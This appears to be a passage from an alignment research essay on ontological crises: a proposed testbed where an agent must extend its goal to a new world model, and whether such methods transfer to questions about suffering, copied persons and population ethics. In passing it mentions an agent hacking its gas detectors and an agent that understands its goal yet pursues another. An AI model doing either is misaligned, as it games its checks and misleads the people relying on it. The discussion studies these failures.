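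Experimenters can use the same set-up to check whether the new data contains hints about the intended reading. They run the test on, say, 200 settlements without letting the agent ask questions. Because they chose each intended reading at random, guessing should succeed in about 25 settlements, give or take five. If the agent succeeds in 50, the new data must contain hints.

A small change makes the test closer to a real ontological crisis. Suppose the only evidence about the goal in the old records is that the owners once praised the agent for rescuing a particular person from a cold room. In the new model that person is a pattern of kind A, so A counts. This leaves four readings, which two answers are enough to tell apart. To use this evidence, the agent has to work out which pattern of cells is the person it rescued, which is the step that existing tests of concept extrapolation leave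 out. An agent that can do this will guess correctly 25% of the time without asking anything, while one that can't will stay at 12.5%. In 200 settlements, the first agent would succeed about 50 times and the second about 25.

The experimenters should also observe how the agent uses the fuel once its questions are answered. If it correctly lists the possible readings of its goal and asks good questions, but then heats the wrong rooms, it has understood the goal without pursuing it. The dispatcher that recited its charter and then hired the cheapest crew failed in the same way.

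The design has the main weakness of a hidden rule. Because the experimenters choose the intended reading at random, an agent that succeeds has shown only that it can find out what they chose, not that it can judge what a person is. A panel would have no basis for judging this either, since the route that signals take seems irrelevant to whether something is a person. The experimenters could instead make the kinds differ in ways that matter to people. One could be a single mind, another a mind shared among several bodies, and the third a recording that replays old conversations. A panel could then have an opinion, but so would a language model that had read human philosophy and fiction, so its first guess would no longer be a fair measure. Experimenters would need both versions and could not compare their scores directly.

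The three kinds are also unrealistically distinct. If the patterns varied continuously from persons to non-persons, each answer could at best halve the range in which the boundary might lie, so three answers would leave at least an eighth of it unsettled.

The largest simplification is that a program answers the agent's questions and can see which kind each pattern belongs to. A human owner who still thought in terms of persons, rooms and stoves would see three people who looked and behaved alike, and would not know why the agent was asking about each one separately. The agent would first have to explain the difference in words the owner understood, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, including the mismatch between the agent's ontology and the owner's.

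## Whether lessons from this problem carry over to other philosophical problems

An agent that passed a test like the one in the winter settlement would show that it can carry one concept into one new model. The result would matter more if the same method helped with questions such as which animals can suffer, and several people have argued that it would.

### One algorithm for many problems

In his 2012 essay on the coin-collecting robot, Dai suggested that one general algorithm for moving from any ontology to any other might settle many ethical problems at once. He had been thinking about two seemingly unrelated questions, what selfishness is and what pain and pleasure are, and realised that both could be ontological crises. He offered the algorithm as a possible alternative to tackling each problem directly, and didn't claim that it was the right way to find out what people value.

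Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) gives a reason to expect such common ground. Among other descriptions of philosophy, it presents it as a way of handling distributional shift. A machine-learning system extrapolates more or less at random when an input differs from anything in its training data. But people sometimes notice that a case is unfamiliar, feel confused and start to reason about it, for example when they ask whether their moral concern should extend to insects or to reinforcement-learning algorithms. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* treats philosophical reasoning as dividing a confusing domain into suitable parts, that is, finding an ontology for it.

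In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares people's existing intuitions and practices to training data. Those intuitions and practices may not determine whether medical experiments on pigs are permissible, and refining the same values in different ways may lead to different answers. Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct extension. People may still want someone to extend their values in their own way, even though they don't fully understand what that way is. The designers of the diamond-making agent are in a similar position when they learn about carbon-14.

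Armstrong and Gorman make a comparable claim about engineering. They argue that solving model splintering would help with almost every approach to AI safety, because the concepts these approaches rely on hold only in ordinary situations. One of their examples is attainable utility preservation, which discourages an agent from changing how well it could achieve various other goals. In typical situations this limits the agent's power and side effects, which is what the designers care about, but in more general situations an agent could satisfy the formal definition and still gain power. Another example is the agent that hacks its gas detectors. In his interview with Filan, Armstrong adds corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. He regards it as the concept of a well-intentioned assistant, extended from humans to superhuman machines.

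These examples show that many safety methods would benefit from a reliable way to extend concepts, but not that one method would work for power, clean air and helpfulness alike. One reader asked Armstrong and Gorman how model splintering differs from ideas that machine-learning researchers already use, such as underspecification, where many predictors fit the data about equally well. If "splintering" covers every failure to generalise, a solution would help almost everywhere by definition, but this wouldn't show that any known method applies that widely.

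Filan asked whether work on the captioned faces would teach researchers much about extending legal equality, or whether each application would need new ideas. Armstrong said a general solution was possible, but that this was a practical question, and that if he already knew the answer he would have a decent theory. He wants simple experiments to lead to a theory solid enough to trust, and doesn't expect to build up from image classifiers to dangerous systems one step at a time. He points out that toy examples, such as imagining oneself on a falling cannonball, helped physicists arrive at relativity. But physicists could then check relativity against measurements, and it is less clear what could be used to check a theory of how to extend equality.

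### Whether the crisis is a special problem

The critic of Armstrong's 2011 typology claims that an agent that generalises its values well will very probably continue to do so in an ontological crisis. If that is right, the crisis is not a special problem. Researchers could study ordinary generalisation, which is easier to test, and expect good results to extend to the crisis.

The prediction is plausible for an agent that has already used the same process to handle many kinds of surprise. But good behaviour so far is weak evidence that an agent has such a process. The different ways of counting rubes all agreed until a furry red cube appeared, and one of vec2vec's translations worked well on Wikipedia text but almost never on medical records. The critic gives no argument that a change of ontology would be any easier to handle.

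An agent can also face philosophical problems without any change of model. A participant in another forum discussion imagined an agent that starts with a perfect world model, and so never has an ontological crisis, but still has to systematize its values. For example, people may judge that pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one is right, that pushing someone onto the track to stop it is wrong, and that using a lever is morally no different from using one's hands. These judgements are hard to reconcile, even though they involve only familiar things.

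Carlsmith acknowledges that philosophers do more than extend concepts. They also resolve puzzles, try to fit the sciences into a coherent whole and propose new ontologies. An agent in an ontological crisis already has its new model, so a method for coping with the crisis wouldn't help it invent one.

A method that generates readings of a concept would add little to Newcomb's problem, although a defender of the testbed could describe it, like almost any philosophical problem, as concept extension. In Newcomb's problem, a person may take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing a small sum. A reliable predictor has put a fortune in the closed box only if it predicted that the person would leave the open one. The defender could say the problem is how "rational choice" extends to a world with such predictors. But philosophers already know both possible answers, and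 they disagree about which arguments are good.

The usual examples may also make ontological crises look easier to resolve than they are. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) observes that in typical examples it is moderately obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. De Blanc's corridor is one such example. A method developed on these cases might fail where people don't know what they want.

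Asking people can fail too, and Carlsmith gives manipulation as an example. An AI that predicts its users' reactions very accurately may know that they will give opposite answers depending on how a question is presented. It then has to decide which presentation is manipulative before it can ask them what counts as manipulation. Experiments with smiling faces avoid this difficulty because the wording of the question hardly affects whether people see a smile.

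### Who can judge the answer

If a method developed on ontological crises proposes an answer about the pigs, somebody has to judge whether that answer is good. Dai's later writing suggests that judging it may require the philosophical competence that the testbed was meant to build.

*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* compares philosophy to Jürgen Schmidhuber's general Turing machine, an idealised computer that may revise its earlier output. The machine solves a problem if it eventually stops revising and its final output is correct, but an observer never knows whether it has stopped revising. Philosophers also keep changing their minds in response to new arguments, so if experimenters scored an AI against current philosophical opinion, the answers they counted as correct might still change.

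Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and updating a hidden state that affects how one does both. Dai doesn't see how anyone could be confident that it would be safe to train a machine only to evaluate arguments and then search for the ones it rates highest. The other two activities are also hard to learn from data, because there are few examples of people proposing new ideas and nobody can observe the hidden state. DivDis and ACE propose readings, and a person can evaluate them. But neither algorithm changes its standard for a sensible reading in response to an argument, as a person might after hearing the case for votes for women.

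One commenter on Dai's essay proposed building better and better models of philosophy and comparing them with each other and with human reasoning kept out of their training. Dai answered that this could easily miss an error, because the models might fail on classes of problems that nobody knew to test. A testbed could miss errors in the same way, since its designers choose the problems.

In 2026 Dai took a bleaker view in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, arguing that people are bad at philosophy, don't realise how bad they are, and don't understand the nature of philosophy well enough to know how to fix this even in principle. The philosopher Toby Ord sympathised with much of the argument but was not sure how to make the claim "humans are bad at philosophy" meaningful. Elsewhere, Dai writes that settling how to deliberate about values seems to need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy so convincing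 that everyone ends up agreeing. Another forum user thought it plausible that no correct way of doing philosophy exists. In that case, people would have to decide which ways they endorse before delegating the work to AI, because an AI could not discover the answer for them.

The commenters on *The Long (Self-)Correction* disagreed about whether reflection has a correct answer to find. One compared it to factorising an enormous number. Someone who finds the factors 2 and 7, then searches for another hundred years and finds nothing else, may still have missed some. Another replied that a number's factors don't depend on the method used to find them, whereas on some views of ethics the result of reflection is itself the goal. If so, a test could still detect a bad process, such as hypnosis, but there would be no independent answer to compare the result with.

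Carlsmith asks for less, because he thinks people need to take the next few steps well without knowing the whole path. He argues that many philosophical mistakes are recoverable and that an AI that is unsure can often ask. In a comment on the essay, Dai objected that human feedback on philosophy is slow and expensive and has no trustworthy final standard. He also worried that an AI might outperform people in most areas but have a distorted philosophy, and that by then it might be too late to stop.

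A testbed is still useful on Carlsmith's position. People can recognise some bad extensions, such as valuing electricity in place of warmth, without a theory of philosophy, so a test can eliminate methods that produce them. But Dai's objection still applies to the methods that pass. Their success would be weak evidence about problems unlike those in the test.

### Which beings can suffer

Human suffering usually involves injury, activity in the nervous system, attempts to escape and a feeling that is bad to have. An insect has some of these features and may lack others. A reinforcement-learning algorithm learns to avoid whatever lowers its reward, but has no body to injure. Extending the concept of suffering to such cases means deciding which features matter when only some of them are present.

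Armstrong's approach could address this part of the problem. An agent could list the readings of "suffering" that fit the human cases, ask people about them and act conservatively while the answer is uncertain. Suppose it has ten units of resources and two readings. On one, only people suffer. On the other, insects suffer too, and a unit spent on them relieves $k$ times as much suffering as a unit spent on people. If the agent spends $p$ units on people, Armstrong's rule of adding logarithms tells it to maximise

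$$\ln p + \ln\big(p + k(10-p)\big)$$

For $k$ greater than 2, the best choice is $p = 5k/(k-1)$. The agent spends about 5.6 units on people if $k$ is 10, and 5.0 if $k$ is 1,000. If $k$ is 2 or less, it spends everything on people. The split is therefore almost the same whether insect relief is ten or a thousand times as effective, and people never get less than half, though this may be a tolerable compromise.

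The method also does not determine whether an insect feels anything. If two beings behaved identically but only one felt pain, matching models by their predictions could not distinguish them, just as it could not distinguish the diamond from the replica. Kosoy and Appel's theory could distinguish them if feeling depends on which computations a brain runs, but philosophers dispute whether it does.

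Carlsmith suggests that some borderline cases matter less because of the features that make them borderline. For instance, a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation may count as alive but have little of what people value in life. This is less reassuring about insects, which are a borderline case partly because people don't know whether they feel pain, and not knowing doesn't make any pain they feel milder.

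### Who is the same person after copying

In ordinary life, the person with a woman's memories and character is also the person with her body. An exact copy would have her memories and character but not her original body, so "the same person" becomes ambiguous, much as "happy" does when a smiling face is captioned SAD. A method that generates readings could offer "whoever has the original body" and "anyone with her memories" as alternatives. Societies can settle which one a will or an electoral law should use by choosing a rule.

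People can also avoid some of the difficult cases. When Armstrong discussed beings that are nearly human, he suggested either drawing the boundary of human rights widely or not creating the cases that would undermine it. A government could likewise ban copying people until it had decided how copies should vote.

Kosoy and Appel's theory would also settle whether an agent can value two exactly identical copies of a person more than one. An agent that cares only about which programs the universe runs, and what they output, can't prefer two copies to one, because both run the same program. Once the copies have different experiences, they run different computations, and the agent can value them separately. But this result comes from the theory's choice of ontology, and the woman about to be copied may not accept it.

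She may also want to know which copy she should expect to be. People who agree on all the physical facts can disagree about this, or about whether the question has an answer, so a better world model wouldn't settle it. Reflection may not settle it either. One commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that the result of reflection depends on the order in which someone learns things, because each lesson affects how they understand the next. She could reach one conclusion if she considers the question before she is copied and a different one if she considers it afterwards, even if she reasons carefully in both cases.

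### How to value populations of different sizes

At first, this problem fits the pattern of concept extrapolation almost perfectly. Let $n$ be the number of people and $a$ their average wellbeing, so that total wellbeing is $na$. When two outcomes have the same number of people, the one with the higher average also has the higher total. If all of someone's settled judgements compare populations of the same size, this spurious correlation is complete, and we can't tell from those judgements whether the person cares about the average or the total.

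The two readings can rank populations differently when the populations differ in size. A hundred people with a wellbeing of 10 have a higher average than 300 people with a wellbeing of 5, but a lower total (1,000 against 1,500). With suitable unlabelled examples, a method like ACE might find both readings and show someone this pair. A single answer might seem enough to choose between them. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, suggests that philosophers plausibly know that average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average wellbeing, isn't the right moral view.

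However, the total also leads to conclusions that many people reject. These three populations illustrate a variant of Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox:

| Population | People and their wellbeing | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 at 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| B | The same 100 at 11, and 900 others at 1 | 2,000 | 2 |
| C | The same 1,000 as in B, all at 3 | 3,000 | 3 |

B seems better than A, because everyone in A becomes better off and the additional people have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because it has a higher total, a higher average and no inequality. It follows that C is better than A, but many people would prefer A. Repeating the steps leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living.

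No utility function can rank B above A, C above B and A above C, so a method that requires every reading to fit all three judgements would have no readings left. Somebody has to give up one of the judgements, and the method doesn't determine which.

Armstrong's conservative rule does give a ranking. Adding the logarithms of the total and the average gives

$$\ln(na) + \ln a = \ln(na^2)$$

so the rule ranks populations by $na^2$. A scores 10,000, C scores 9,000 and B scores 4,000. The rule therefore prefers A to C, as many people do, but it puts B last, although everyone in A is better off in B. It also still prefers a large enough population with very low wellbeing. At a wellbeing of 0.1, any population of more than a million people beats A. The rule has made a choice between the conflicting judgements, and philosophers would still have to ask whether it was a good one.

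### What would count as transfer

Researchers would have evidence of transfer if they developed a method on one kind of ontology change and then found that, without further adjustment, it did better than a baseline on a different philosophical task. Before the test, they would have to fix every setting, including how many readings the method generates, what it treats as simple and when it asks for help. ACE, for example, used different forms of its loss for different datasets, which such a test would not allow. The baseline should be the same system without the method, but with as much computing time and as many human answers, because a benefit from extra computation or human help could otherwise look like transfer.

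For example, researchers could develop a method on settlements in which "person" splits into three kinds, then give it judgements about populations of equal size and see whether it detects that the average and the total will diverge when sizes differ. A language model's training data may already include books on population ethics that explain this, so the researchers would need to invent a problem with the same structure. Because there is no agreed correct answer, they would have to score whether the method identified the ambiguity and listed the main readings. A harder version would supply conflicting judgements, like those about A, B and C, and test whether the method reports the conflict or forces a ranking.

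None of the experiments described in earlier sections tested whether lessons from this problem carry over to other philosophical problems. ACE was applied to captioned faces and then to detecting tampered measurements, but its designers specified the direction in which the classifiers should disagree, and neither task is philosophical. Dai, Armstrong, Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog don't report trying such a test in the works discussed here either.

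The closest proposal is a plan by Carl Shulman, which Bentham's Bulldog describes. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions, for instance, and another to simplicity. The developers would see which AI did best on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, and then trust its answers to philosophical questions. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is arguably the most promising plan of its kind but says it might fail, because good reasoning about checkable questions may mostly consist of finding simple theories that fit the data, while ethics may also require the right starting intuitions.

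The plan depends on the chosen way of reasoning carrying over to new fields, but it doesn't test this, because it applies that reasoning only where nobody can check the result. Researchers could test part of this now by choosing the existing system that does best at mathematics and physics and then checking how well it forecasts. But forecasters eventually learn what happened, while ethics, as Carlsmith points out, never provides such empirical feedback. We can observe that philosophers have come to agree, but that doesn't show they are right.
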